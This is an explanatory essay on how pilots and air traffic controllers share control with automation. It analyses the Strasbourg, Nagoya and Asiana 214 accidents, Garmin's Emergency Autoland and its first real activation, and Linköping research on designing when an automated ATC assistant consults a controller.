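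If that explanation is right, the autopilot's goal and plan matched the crew's, and the mismatch was at the implementation level, in a number whose unit depended on the mode. The pilots could have noticed it at the physical level, since the vertical speed indicator was at its limit for the last 41 seconds before the aircraft hit the mountain, the nose was unusually low and the speed was rising. They could also have noticed it at the level of plans by comparing height with distance. Air Inter's procedures required that comparison, but making it at 9 miles would have left them only 18 seconds to react.

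Checking the number itself was harder. Airbus taught pilots to confirm on the main display whatever they selected on the panel, but that display repeated the selected heading, height and speed, not the angle or rate of descent. The panel window identified the mode in letters about a third as tall as the digits, and a pilot could read these letters only from directly in front. The main display also put a box around a new mode for ten seconds. But a pilot who had forgotten to change the mode would have had to notice that the expected label was missing, which is harder than noticing a label that has appeared.

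Airbus later changed the panel window to show vertical speed with four digits. A pilot who wants 3.3 degrees and sees 3,300 is now much more likely to catch the mistake before the descent starts.

### Nagoya: landing and climbing away at the same time

China Airlines flight 140, from Taipei, was on a routine approach with the copilot flying by hand. At about 1,000 feet he accidentally pressed the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. This account follows *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the official report of Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

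| The pilots | The automation and the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The copilot presses the go-around lever by mistake | Thrust increases, and the aircraft rises above the glide path |
| He pushes the control wheel forward to get back down | The flight director calls for a climb |
| The crew engages the autopilots without leaving go-around mode | The autopilots try to climb |
| The copilot keeps pushing, on the captain's instructions | The autopilot moves the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit |
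| The captain takes the controls, gives up the landing and decides to climb away | The nose rises steeply, and the aircraft stalls and crashes |

The copilot's wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot could also move the stabiliser, the large surface to which the elevators are attached, and used it to compensate for the copilot's push, as the FAA describes in *Airbus 300B4-622R*. The harder he tried to push the nose down, the further the stabiliser moved towards a position that would raise it. For a while the two roughly cancelled out, so it was hard to tell from the flight path how far out of balance the aircraft was. When the captain decided to climb, he finally had the same goal as the autopilot, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that adding thrust pitched the aircraft up beyond control. The crash killed 264 of the 271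 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

The mismatch was at the level of goals, since the crew wanted to land and the automation was set to climb. (One could also call it a mismatch of plans, because a go-around is a standard part of an approach.) The captain noticed it at the level of goals. On the cockpit voice recording, he tells the copilot to disengage the go-around lever, which the copilot had triggered, and later he mentions the go-around mode again. He knew the automation was set to climb, but the crew still failed to stop it.

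The crew did not know the stabiliser's position, which is information at the physical level. They could have read it from the trim indicator or suspected it from the heavy control wheel, but no alarm warned them that the stabiliser was opposing their control inputs. Seeing the automation's goal gave them a reason to intervene, but did not show them how to change that goal or how the last half-minute had affected the aircraft.

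Airbus had responded to similar incidents before the accident by offering airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed or pulled hard on the wheel in go-around mode. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines planned to install it when the computers next needed repair. On 3 May 1994, a week after the crash, Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the airline to install it. The modification changes what pilots can set but does not change the display. A pilot can now overrule the autopilot by pushing hard on the wheel, without having to remember which button cancels the mode.

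### San Francisco: an autothrottle that was on but not holding speed

Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco on a clear morning with 307 people on board. The radio beam for the descent path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the path by eye. An experienced captain who was still training on the 777 was flying, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot observing.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the aircraft joined the final approach course about 14 miles out, slightly above a 3-degree path. The controller asked the crew to keep 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway, and by that point the aircraft was well above the path. To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had already set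 that altitude for a possible go-around, and it was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In response, the autothrottle switched to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The captain then lowered the nose. The target speed of 137 knots was still set on the panel, and none of the three pilots noticed the change of mode. The autothrottle was still switched on, although the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that the pilots had shut it off. Leaving it on was worse in one respect than shutting it off, because a pilot who glanced at the switch could have assumed that the autothrottle was controlling speed.

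Asiana required its crews to have the approach stable by 500 feet. At that height the aircraft was only slightly above the path, and its speed had just reached the correct 137 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the speed was falling quickly and the aircraft was about to drop through the path. The thrust levers were still at idle, and the descent rate was about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the usual 700 or so. At around 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

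Here the mismatch arose at the implementation level. Everyone agreed on the runway, the path and the speed, but the pilots were wrong about which part of the system was controlling the speed. They could have noticed this at the same level from the HOLD label, or at the physical level from the falling speed and the idle levers. At the level of plans, the approach looked almost right at 500 feet, so a display that showed only progress against the plan would have reassured the pilots when they needed a warning.

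The label "HOLD" may not have helped, because someone new to the aircraft could easily think it means that the autothrottle is holding the speed, when it means that the levers stay put. Besides criticizing the pilots, the NTSB listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the autothrottle and the autopilot's flight director, which it said Boeing's documentation described inadequately.

The investigation led to 27 recommendations, including 15 from the NTSB to the FAA, two to Boeing and four to Asiana. One asked Boeing to develop and evaluate a change to the automatic flight systems of its wide-body aircraft to help prevent the combination of speed and height from becoming dangerously low. The other asked Boeing to state in the 777's operating manual that, with the autopilot and both flight directors off, the autothrottle goes into a speed mode and holds the selected speed. The NTSB, which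 can recommend changes but not order them, also asked the FAA to require Boeing to explain and demonstrate to pilots when the autothrottle does not protect them from low speed.

### How much a better display would have changed

The Strasbourg accident is the strongest case for a better display. The French commission thought it highly probable that pilots would confuse "33" with "3.3", and found the mistake nearly impossible to detect from the number alone. It also said instructors often saw this type of error in A320 training. But it could not show that the panel's layout had caused this accident, or that another layout would have prevented it.

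The new four-digit window helps while the pilot is dialling and probably looking at it. It should help a captain who has forgotten the mode or who dials "33" out of habit. It would do little if the panel had corrupted a correct selection on its way to the autopilot, because the window would have shown the right number.

Once the descent had begun, the pilots would have had to notice a better display among several that were already correct. The vertical speed indicator was amber and at its limit, but both pilots were busy with the aircraft's sideways position. Repeating the selected rate on the main display would have fixed a real gap in the design, but the pilots might still not have read it. In the simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, nine experienced pilots looked at a mode label but did not act on it.

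The captain's record suggests that attention mattered at least as much as the instruments. Six weeks earlier, another A320 under his control had unexpectedly reached a descent rate of 5,000 feet a minute while levelling off, and he overrode the autopilot to flatten the descent. The situations differed in many ways, and one incident proves little, but he had detected an abnormal descent in an A320 before.

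At Strasbourg the captain had more to do, because the radar guidance had left the aircraft where he had to correct the track, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent at almost the same time. The commission also criticised the crew for communicating little and omitting checks. When the speed rose, the captain extended the airbrakes without asking why an aircraft on a normal descent would be accelerating. The commission took this as a sign that he was almost totally confident the autopilot was doing what he had asked, although he was generally wary of the A320.

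An audible warning could have reached the pilots wherever they were looking, but their aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain. The commission listed its absence among the factors in the accident because it deprived the crew of a last warning. Such an alarm interrupts whatever the pilots are doing and signals them to climb. With a mountain a few seconds away, that may be more useful than information about modes or angles.

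Inexperience with the aircraft also played a part. The captain had flown more than 8,800 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320, according to the FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022). The copilot had 61 hours on the type. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft before they have a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. Airlines can avoid pairing two newcomers, but some pilots will always be new to an aircraft, which is a good reason to design panels for someone with 60 hours on it.

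The effects of training and display are harder to separate in the San Francisco accident. More training might have taught the captain what HOLD meant, though a plainer label might have made that training unnecessary. The NTSB also pointed to fatigue, poor coordination between the pilots, weak supervision by the instructor and too little training in visual approaches. A plainer label would not have corrected the high approach that led to the hurried mode selection, but it might have given three tired pilots a better chance of noticing the speed before the aircraft descended to 200 feet.

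At Nagoya a display of the automation's goal would have added almost nothing, because the captain already knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode. A loud warning about the stabiliser might have helped. The modification that disconnected the autopilot would have dealt with the conflict more directly, if the copilot's push was hard enough to trigger it.

The claim that a better display would have prevented an accident is therefore plausible for Strasbourg, weaker for San Francisco and mostly wrong for Nagoya. Even where the claim is true, a better display may not be the best remedy. An accident usually needs several things to go wrong together, so the aircraft would often have landed safely if any one of them had not happened. At Strasbourg this might apply to the two-digit window, the late change of plan and the missing height check. To choose between remedies, a designer also needs to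 know how many other accidents each would prevent, what it would cost and what new errors it might introduce.

### What accident reports can't count

An accident report traces the causes of a crash, so it leaves out flights on which the same equipment worked well and most flights on which a pilot dialled in the wrong number but corrected it within seconds. The reports on these three accidents therefore can't show how often the knob on the A320 panel misled crews.

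From reported incidents, the French commission estimated that a crew failed for some time to notice this sort of mode error about once in 100,000 flying hours. That would be roughly 14 cases in the 1.4 million hours that A320s had flown by the end of 1992. If the estimate is right, nearly all of those crews found the error in time. But the estimate depends on pilots reporting their own mistakes, and the commission acknowledged that airlines sent back little information of this kind. It also had no systematic comparison with other aircraft types, so it could not say whether the A320's panel was worse than the alternatives.

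The same limitation applies to broader conclusions about automation. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said when the agency presented its findings on Asiana 214 that the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) also quotes him as saying that automation has made aviation safer. Both statements can be true, but an accident investigation can establish only the first. Establishing the second requires accident rates for comparable flights with and without the automation.

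Tests before certification can also miss the problem. The authorities accepted the A320's autopilot panel only after four crews had made 20 simulator flights and 50 real ones. Such a programme can reveal an awkward control or an excessive workload, but it has almost no chance of catching an error that goes unnoticed once in 100,000 hours. Pilots who know that observers are recording their mistakes may also check the panel more carefully than a crew would on an ordinary flight like the one to Strasbourg.

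## A landing ordered with one button

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit equipment, sells a system called Emergency Autoland that lets a passenger with no piloting experience land a light aircraft by pressing a button. The passenger decides only that the aircraft should land, and the system picks an airport and a runway, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop.

Such a system is mainly useful in small aircraft, which often have only one pilot. Siegel and Hansman, in *Development of an Autoland System for General Aviation Aircraft*, note that accidents from engine failure, disorientation or an incapacitated pilot are far more frequent in private and business flying than in commercial flying. Garmin's system was first certified in May 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October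 2026, including nearly 250 retrofits.

### From the button to the runway

Passengers can reach the button, which is usually under a clear guard. Autoland can also start without it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three triggers: unstable flight, a long period without pilot input, and a loss of cabin pressure.

AOPA's *Hands Off* describes the steps that lead to Autoland in unstable flight. The equipment first nudges the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot resists the nudges for a while, the autopilot levels the aircraft, and if nobody switches that off, Autoland begins. After a loss of cabin pressure, a separate emergency descent mode comes first. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet. Autoland then takes over if nobody has switched the descent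 mode off.

The system waits before taking control so that someone can cancel a false alarm. The delay lasts up to ten seconds after a button press and two minutes after an automatic start. The system then sends the emergency transponder code, makes a Mayday call, looks for an airport and flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that these 25 seconds give controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way.

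A second radio message gives the aircraft's position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes left to landing. It also gives a reason, "pilot incapacitation". The system repeats its messages every five minutes on the emergency frequency and every 90 seconds on the local frequency when the aircraft is close to the airport.

If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles to lose height. It then follows a satellite-guided approach with wheels and flaps down. Just above the runway, it uses a radar altimeter to determine when to raise the nose for touchdown. After landing, it brakes along the centreline and, on most types, shuts down the engine. Garmin's engineers first practised landings on imaginary runways 5,000 feet above Kansas, so that mistakes would do no harm. According to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, they made hundreds of these landings before the first on a real runway in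 February 2016.

### How it picks the airport

Autoland considers airports that have a published satellite-guided approach and are within 200 nautical miles, or within range of the remaining fuel if that is less. It ranks them by runway length and width, distance, fuel, wind, weather, terrain, airspace type and whether the airport has a control tower. It avoids the busiest airports if it can. The ranking takes less than a second.

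The aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights. Piper wanted at least 5,000 feet of runway for the M600 but accepted 4,500 if there was no other choice. A sturdy aircraft may fly through light rain to reach a better airport, while a lighter one goes around the rain or lands elsewhere. If the aircraft is already in rain heavier than its limit, the system relaxes the limit, since turning back may be no better. The system keeps checking the weather and can change its choice until the aircraft reaches the final approach fix, where the last descent begins.

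The engineers took it as a good sign when Garmin's test pilots reviewed the choices and said they would have made the same ones. This is a sensible check, but people accept a reasonable answer more readily than they reach it themselves. It would have been a harder test to have the pilots choose first and then compare the answers.

In the terms of the six levels, these weights are values, and Piper settled them long before the flight on which they matter.

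| Level | Who settles it | What the occupants see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frame | Whoever presses the button, or the system when a trigger occurs | A message that Autoland is active |
| 5. Goals | Garmin, in the design: land soon at a suitable airport | The airport and the time of arrival |
| 4. Values | The aircraft's manufacturer, through the weights | Nothing |
| 3. Plans | The system, in flight | The route on a map and the next manoeuvres |
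| 2. Implementation | The system, in flight | Speed, altitude, heading, remaining fuel |
| 1. Physical | The system, in flight | The controls moving, and a warning to keep hands and feet away |

The occupants therefore see information at every level except values. Garmin replaced the pilot's displays with simpler ones, labelled in words such as "speed" and "altitude", and tested them with non-pilots, including its human resources staff. Plane & Pilot's *The Garmin Autoland Activation Sequence* adds that after landing the screens show how to undo the seat belts and open the door.

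Passengers can't change any part of the landing. They can talk to air traffic control through a headset, but the aircraft will not follow a controller's instructions. It doesn't detect other aircraft or respond to its own collision warnings, and it may land against the direction of other traffic. Older versions of the software don't check whether a runway is closed, and the aircraft will land even if there is a snowplough on the runway.

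People on board can only cancel the automatic landing. They can do this at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel or the autopilot key on the panel. This is quick and familiar for a pilot who has recovered, but if a passenger did it after seeing the snowplough, nobody on board would be able to fly the aircraft.

### The first emergency, with two conscious pilots

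Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, in a different emergency from the one Garmin had designed it for. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* quotes the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin lost pressure rapidly as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, and the system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

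The pilots left the system engaged, watched what it did and tried to use the radio. The operator said they left it engaged because of cloud, mountains, ice, a loss of pressure they couldn't explain, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" working of Garmin's emergency systems. It also said the crew was ready to take over if anything went wrong.

Meanwhile the automated voice announced on the frequency that the pilot was incapacitated. At one point it said the aircraft was two miles south of the airport and would land in 19 minutes, and the aircraft then flew a wide circle before lining up. A pilot in another aircraft heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure, make a couple of calls and fall silent. The tower controller described the King Air as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other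 traffic, and the aircraft landed safely.

Several news outlets repeated the broadcast as fact. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* later carried an update saying that the crew had made a conscious decision. The broadcast gave the wrong cause because Autoland transmits the same explanation for every emergency. The Civil Aviation Authority also advises controllers to assume a medical emergency on board. In Colorado this seems to have done little harm, because a controller would have cleared the way for a depressurised aircraft too. It could do more harm if the crew needed a particular kind of help.

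The account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer, which had an obvious interest in presenting the episode as a deliberate choice. It is believable, since leaving a working system alone in cloud over mountains is cautious, but it is unclear how much the crew decided. According to the FAA, after an emergency descent the system checks whether the pilot responds and takes over only if there is no input. The Civil Aviation Authority says it takes over unless someone has switched the descent mode off. The two conscious pilots either saw a prompt and let it pass, missed it while dealing with masks and checklists, or never got one.

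The cause of the pressure loss also remains unconfirmed. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a news report copied in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*, a thread on an Italian aviation forum. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reported in early January that the FAA was investigating. Neither agency appears to have published findings since. Garmin confirmed the activation and successful landing and promised details later.

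In October 2026, Daleo's *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* still counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That activation tested the descent, the approach and the landing, but hardly tested the choice of airport, because the flight was already bound for Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, according to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

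### Non-pilots who could refuse a landing

In *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots*, Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues (2015) designed controls for people without flight training to operate a military vehicle that would drive on roads and take off vertically. The operator could steer it with a wheel and pedals, set a speed, heading or altitude, draw a route on a map, or press a button for a goal. One goal button, "Land Now", was similar to Garmin's and told the vehicle to find a safe place and land there.

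Six people from a robotics institute tried landings in a simulator, 16 under each of three arrangements. In the first, they steered and decided whether to land. In the second, the automation did both, and in the third, the automation steered while they decided. Some landing zones had an obstacle, and others had ground too soft to land on, which the simulated sensors couldn't detect.

| | Person flies and decides | Automation flies and decides | Automation flies, person decides |
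|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a scale of 0 to 60 | 21.4 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Distance from the centre of the landing zone | 11.7 m | 1.6 m | 1.4 m |
| Time to land | 94 s | 66 s | 65 s |
| Wrong decisions to land or abort | 1.0% | 37.9% | 3.2% |

The 37.9% largely reflects how the researchers set up the landings, so it doesn't predict how often a real system would fail. In each set of 16 landings, four had soft ground and two had a planted sensor error, so the automation was bound to be wrong in six, or 37.5%. The more useful result is that people caught nearly all of these errors while the automation did the flying. They felt less safe when they couldn't overrule it, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 against 4.5 in the shared arrangement.

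The researchers assigned each arrangement and nobody could switch between them, so the experiment didn't test whether non-pilots benefit from a choice of levels. The arrangement that did best was very close to a goal-only interface, with the added decision of whether to land here. That suggests most of the benefit may come from being able to veto a landing rather than from being able to steer, but the evidence is limited because there were only six participants, all from a robotics institute.

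Autoland gives passengers no such veto. The experimental vehicle aborted by default and landed only if the operator confirmed. Autoland shouldn't copy this, because if a passenger was too frightened to press "confirm", the aircraft would keep circling until it ran out of fuel. Landing by default, with a button to go round again, would let a passenger avoid the snowplough. But some passengers would press the button for no good reason, and each extra approach uses fuel and time that an unconscious pilot may not have. Garmin's choice is defensible, but it depends on blocked runways being rare and on controllers having time to clear them.

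### When the goal is enough

Autoland's single button suits a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot because more control would be of little use to them. Someone who doesn't know what a safe approach speed is can't improve on the one the system has chosen. They don't need to discuss the goal either, because everyone on board wants to land safely near medical help. The system can also be wrong quite often and still be worth using, because a poor choice of airport or a hard landing is better than flying on until the fuel runs out.

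Each of these reasons can fail separately. A passenger may know something the weights leave out, such as that only one of two nearby towns has a hospital that can treat a stroke. Landing soon is then still the right goal, but the system has chosen the wrong airport, and the passenger can see that airport on the screen but can't change it.

All three reasons are weaker when a competent pilot is aboard. The pilot can fly, may prefer another airport and has a fallback that is often perfectly good. In *Emergency Autoland*, an EASA guide, Franklin (2021) says that nobody should use the system when the pilot is fully capable of landing. In Colorado, though, the system started by itself, and the pilots had to decide whether to stop it.

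By leaving Autoland engaged, the pilots gave up every adjustment short of taking over. With the ordinary controls they could, for example, have changed the destination and kept the autopilot on. Under Autoland they couldn't follow a controller's instruction to turn, avoid another aircraft, choose a different runway or stop the announcement that they were incapacitated. They could presumably have cancelled it and then set up the normal autopilot, so "all-or-nothing" is a slight exaggeration. But that would have taken several minutes of extra work while wearing masks and flying in cloud, after the cabin had lost pressure for no known reason.

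Garmin could offer something in between with few changes to the system. Autoland already ranks the airports, so it could let a pilot pick the second on the list. It could also let the pilot press a key that changes the broadcast to say the crew is conscious. The strongest argument against more pilot control is that people short of oxygen often feel fine and decide badly. Yet Autoland already lets such a pilot cancel everything with one press, which would be a much more dangerous mistake than picking the second-best airport while the automation keeps flying.

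## Air traffic control with an automated assistant

The pilots over Colorado could only leave Autoland running or switch it off. Air traffic controllers could face the same choice when automation takes over more of their work, unless the system can pass them one decision and keep handling the rest. Researchers at Linköping University designed a procedure for this, called the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, and published it in 2022. The name refers to the moment when an automated system reaches the limit of what it may decide alone.

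At that moment, the automation usually stops or sounds an alarm, and a person takes over. The person then has to understand both the traffic and what the automation was doing with it, which may take longer than handling the traffic by hand from the start. The person may also be out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described such effects in 1983 as ironies of automation, and reviewers have since found many of them unresolved.

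### Two aircraft and a sector border

Each controller who handles aircraft between airports is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. The controller keeps aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The designers imagined a future system that keeps aircraft separated by itself and carries out the controller's plans, so it works mainly on the three lower levels of cognitive control. The controller works mostly on the three upper levels, setting goals, weighing them against each other and dealing with other sectors.

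In one example, flights SAS123 and KLM456 are at the same altitude, and SAS123 will pass less than 5 miles behind KLM456. The system has ruled out a change of speed or altitude because of factors such as wind and other traffic. The most efficient remaining solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right, but this would bring it too close to the neighbouring sector. A left turn would also keep the aircraft apart without breaking any rules, but SAS123 would have to fly further.

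The required distance from a sector border is typically half the separation distance, which is 2.5 miles here. If aircraft on both sides keep to it, they are always at least 5 miles apart, even if neither controller knows about the other's traffic. The right turn would take SAS123 1.7 miles closer to the border than the rule permits:

2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8 miles from the border

An aircraft on the other side may fly 2.5 miles from the border, so the two could come within 0.8 + 2.5 = 3.3 miles of each other. The turn is safe only if there is no such aircraft, or if the neighbouring controller keeps it away from the border. Controllers routinely make such trade-offs, and one who wanted the shorter route would call the neighbouring controller and ask. The system calculates that the exception would probably cause no trouble, but has neither the authority nor the means to arrange it.

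### The same problem as a plan and as a goal

The system can present this to the controller at different levels. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, an earlier draft of the design by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, gives one version in which the system names the two flights and asks, "should I turn SAS123 left or right?" This is a question about plans. To answer it, the controller has to find both aircraft on the radar screen, work out what each turn would lead to, notice the problem with the border and then compare the two turns with the goals for the sector.

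In the other version, the system requests permission to let SAS123 fly 1.7 miles closer to the next sector than allowed, to solve a conflict optimally, and adds that it has detected no conflicting traffic there. The controller only has to decide whether to ask the neighbour for an exception. In the designers' analysis, the information is at the level of goals and the decision is at the level of values, because it involves weighing a safety margin against a shorter flight. The system has already translated the choice of turn into these terms, a step that the "left or right" question leaves to the controller, and it translates the controller's answer back into a turn.

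In the published design, the question about plans became a request to approve a right turn of a specified number of degrees. The two versions then have the same level of automation and differ only in the level of cognitive control.

The second version looks easier to answer, but it also gives the reason for the turn, the size of the exception and the state of the neighbouring sector. A question about the plan could include these facts too: "Turn SAS123 right by 10 degrees? This takes it 1.7 miles into the border margin, and there is no traffic on the other side." A controller might answer this just as quickly and would also know what the aircraft was about to do. To find out whether the level itself helps, researchers would have to compare versions that contain the same facts.

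Neither version states how much longer the left turn is. A controller deciding whether a phone call is worth making would want to know whether it saves two miles or twenty. "Optimally" only indicates that the system ranks the right turn higher. Because the choice is about values, the extra distance from refusing the right turn is probably the most useful number the message could contain, and adding it would take only a few words.

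### Four phases and a window of time

The designers divide the procedure into four phases.

| Phase | In the example |
|---|---|
| Identifying the need | The system detects the conflict, compares the solutions with the rules and goals, and finds that the best one needs an exception |
| Evaluating whether, when and how to consult | It checks how busy the controller is and picks a moment |
| Perception and response | The controller reads the message, decides whether to contact the neighbour, and answers |
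| Implementation | The system turns SAS123 right after a yes, and left after a no or no answer |

The second phase depends on three points in time. The last is the deadline for an answer, just before SAS123 has to begin its turn. The second is the latest moment the system may show the message, which is a fixed interval before the deadline so that the controller always has the same minimum time to think. The first is the horizon, which the controller can adjust within limits.

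The designers give no durations, but suppose the turn has to begin at 10:20, the minimum thinking time is two minutes and the horizon is eight minutes before the deadline. The message may appear at any time from 10:12 to 10:18. If the controller is on the phone until 10:15, the system waits. If the controller is still too busy at 10:18, the system turns SAS123 left without showing the message. An earlier horizon would give the system more time to choose from, but it would also show messages about conflicts that a change in the weather might remove, and the messages could pile up.

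The left turn is the safe default, so a controller who misses the message wastes some of the airline's fuel but endangers nobody. The designers restrict the procedure to cases like this and leave anything critical to alarms and backup systems. They also suggest that a rise in missed messages would be a sign of a problem with the arrangement.

The default must stay available for as long as the question is open. In the example both turns start at the same place, so waiting rules out neither. In other traffic the left turn might have to start a minute earlier than the right one, and the deadline would then have to be a minute earlier too. The system would also need to check that no other aircraft had moved into the path of the left turn during the wait.

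The timing adapts from minute to minute, but designers choose the level of the message in advance and keep it constant. One reason is that controllers who always get the same kind of question know what to expect. The designers also assume that a person's work stays at about the same level, because it follows from the person's role. In the draft, Nylin and colleagues add the more practical reason that the system could not detect a change of level in real time, though they think it could estimate workload and attention from eye movements and from how the controller uses the equipment.

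The assumption about roles may not hold for long. The operator in the simulated drone scenario moved between plans and the overall situation several times in under a minute. A controller working out a tight turn for one aircraft may look free because no calls are waiting, so the system might choose that moment to ask about goals. Timing questions by workload would help only if the controller was thinking at the right level during quiet moments.

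This design exists only on paper. The researchers created the traffic situation in a real-time simulator, but the automation had not been built, so they scripted the aircraft to fly as if it had instructed them. They used the playback to chart who would perceive, decide or do what, and at which level. They assumed that the system had a correct and extensive model of the traffic and accurate information about how busy the controller was. They did not measure whether controllers answered faster, made better decisions or felt less surprised, so the reduction in overload and stressful handovers is still a prediction.

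The appearance of the message was also left for later. Linköping University lists a 2024 paper by Nylin and three colleagues on glyphs (small graphic symbols) for starting communication between people and automation.

### Controllers try an assistant

Sweden expects more air traffic and too few controllers to handle it. Lundberg and colleagues, who included staff from the country's air navigation service, therefore designed an assistant that controllers could give tasks to. In 2025 they reported on a workshop where controllers tried it. Of the three experts on site, one had 25 years of experience, another had 35, and the third had trained as a controller but never worked as one. A fourth person took part online in a more limited way, and a fifth joined for the design session. Only two controllers tested the prototypes, in a simulator, while the others watched and commented.

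The first prototype used a variant of the Reduced Autonomy Workspace. An assistant in a neighbouring sector made contact to coordinate a route that passed near the controller's sector. In the second prototype, the assistant offered to manage one flight that crossed the paths of three others and to solve the conflicts. Every message had a timer, and if the controller did nothing, the assistant took a default action.

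The participants thought the border coordination was workable. They even found that it showed too much, because they had no interest in the details of traffic in somebody else's sector. This fits the idea that a question about an exception need not include the aircraft positions behind it. But these controllers were receiving the request, while the controller in the SAS123 example has to decide whether to make one about aircraft in his or her own sector. Controllers may care more about the details when the traffic is theirs.

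The controllers reacted much less favourably to the second prototype. They thought traffic was uncertain and closely linked, so another aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and upset the assistant's solution. They didn't know how the assistant would then react. They also worried that they would lose their skills if the assistant handled most conflicts and gave only some difficult ones back to them.

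The second prototype also displayed the wrong details. It highlighted the traffic situation, which the controllers would already have known from working in that sector. They wanted to know what the assistant would take into account and how it would cope with changes to the other flights.

This is awkward for the SAS123 example, in which the system has to detect and solve conflicts before it prompts the controller about the border. The controllers accepted a version of that prompt but doubted that they could delegate detecting and solving the conflicts. With so few participants, another group might well have been more willing. But their objection is about how traffic behaves, and it would apply to any assistant that handles one flight while neighbouring flights remain free to change course.

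The group then designed a third assistant and had it running in the simulator before the workshop ended. It deals with a flight from Norway to Poland that cannot fly direct at first because of an area over Germany, and has to start on a more easterly route. If the aircraft stays on that route too long, it also has to go round a restricted area, which makes the detour longer. The aircraft sometimes cannot turn for up to 30 minutes. At present the controller has to keep checking whether the turn is possible yet, using a tool that tests possible routes.

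With the new assistant, the controller delegates this check soon after take-off. When a direct route clears the restricted area, the assistant reports it and opens another tool, which shows whether the route conflicts with other traffic. The controller spends about ten seconds looking at the result, then makes the final decision. Two brief exchanges with the assistant replace the repeated checking.

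Participants trusted the assistant to test for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the controllers were judging the existing tools for these tests, and that they trusted the conflict tool less. They also mention that people may be more cautious when a task serves safety than when it serves efficiency. If the conflict tool is the problem, controllers would eventually give the assistant more work if the tool improved, but if the caution comes from the goal, they may want to keep the conflict check however good the tool becomes. The workshop could not separate the two explanations, because the less trusted tool was also the one that served safety.

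### Missed problems in the air, at sea and on the railway

In 2024, Linköping researchers and specialists in shipping and rail published a comparison of how operators find and handle problems in air, ship and train traffic control. The designers of the Reduced Autonomy Workspace had named ship and train traffic as the next places to use it. Two experienced operators from air traffic control and three each from ship and train traffic control attended the main workshop. They used sticky notes to list the steps they would take, arranged them along a timeline and assigned them to the six levels. The researchers then refined the timelines.

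Each group worked on one situation that was difficult but not unusual, in which an operator noticed a problem late.

| | Air | Sea | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator missed | Two aircraft that were going to come too close | A ship that had missed a turn and was heading for shallow water | A stop signal that should have been changed to "go" |
| How it came to light | The controller returned to monitoring after a call from another aircraft | The operator resumed scanning after a call from another ship | The driver stopped and telephoned |
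| What happens if nobody acts | The risk grows | The risk grows | The train waits and the delay grows |
| What the operator can do | Instruct the aircraft | Inform and advise the ship | Set the signals and switches |

In all three cases the information had been available for some time. In the air traffic case, a conflict detection tool had displayed the conflict for four or five minutes before the controller noticed it, just in time to keep the aircraft apart. The researchers concluded that brighter displays or more alarms were unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. They thought controllers had difficulty switching between watching all the traffic and working on one problem, which is also when a well-timed message could help most.

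The timelines show operators reading positions and signals at the lowest levels and making decisions at higher ones, with little help moving between the two. This supports the complaint that motivated the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, that people do most of the translation between levels themselves. Today's work is also far from the designers' example. A controller who reads altitudes off a radar display isn't working mainly with goals and values, so a question asked only in those terms wouldn't fit the job as it exists now.

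The comparison also showed that operators decide for themselves what belongs to a problem. One controller may see a conflict between two aircraft, while another includes a third that the solution will affect. A detection tool may group the aircraft differently from both, because it uses predicted paths that change with the wind. A question based on the assistant's own grouping may therefore be about the wrong problem, even if it is well worded.

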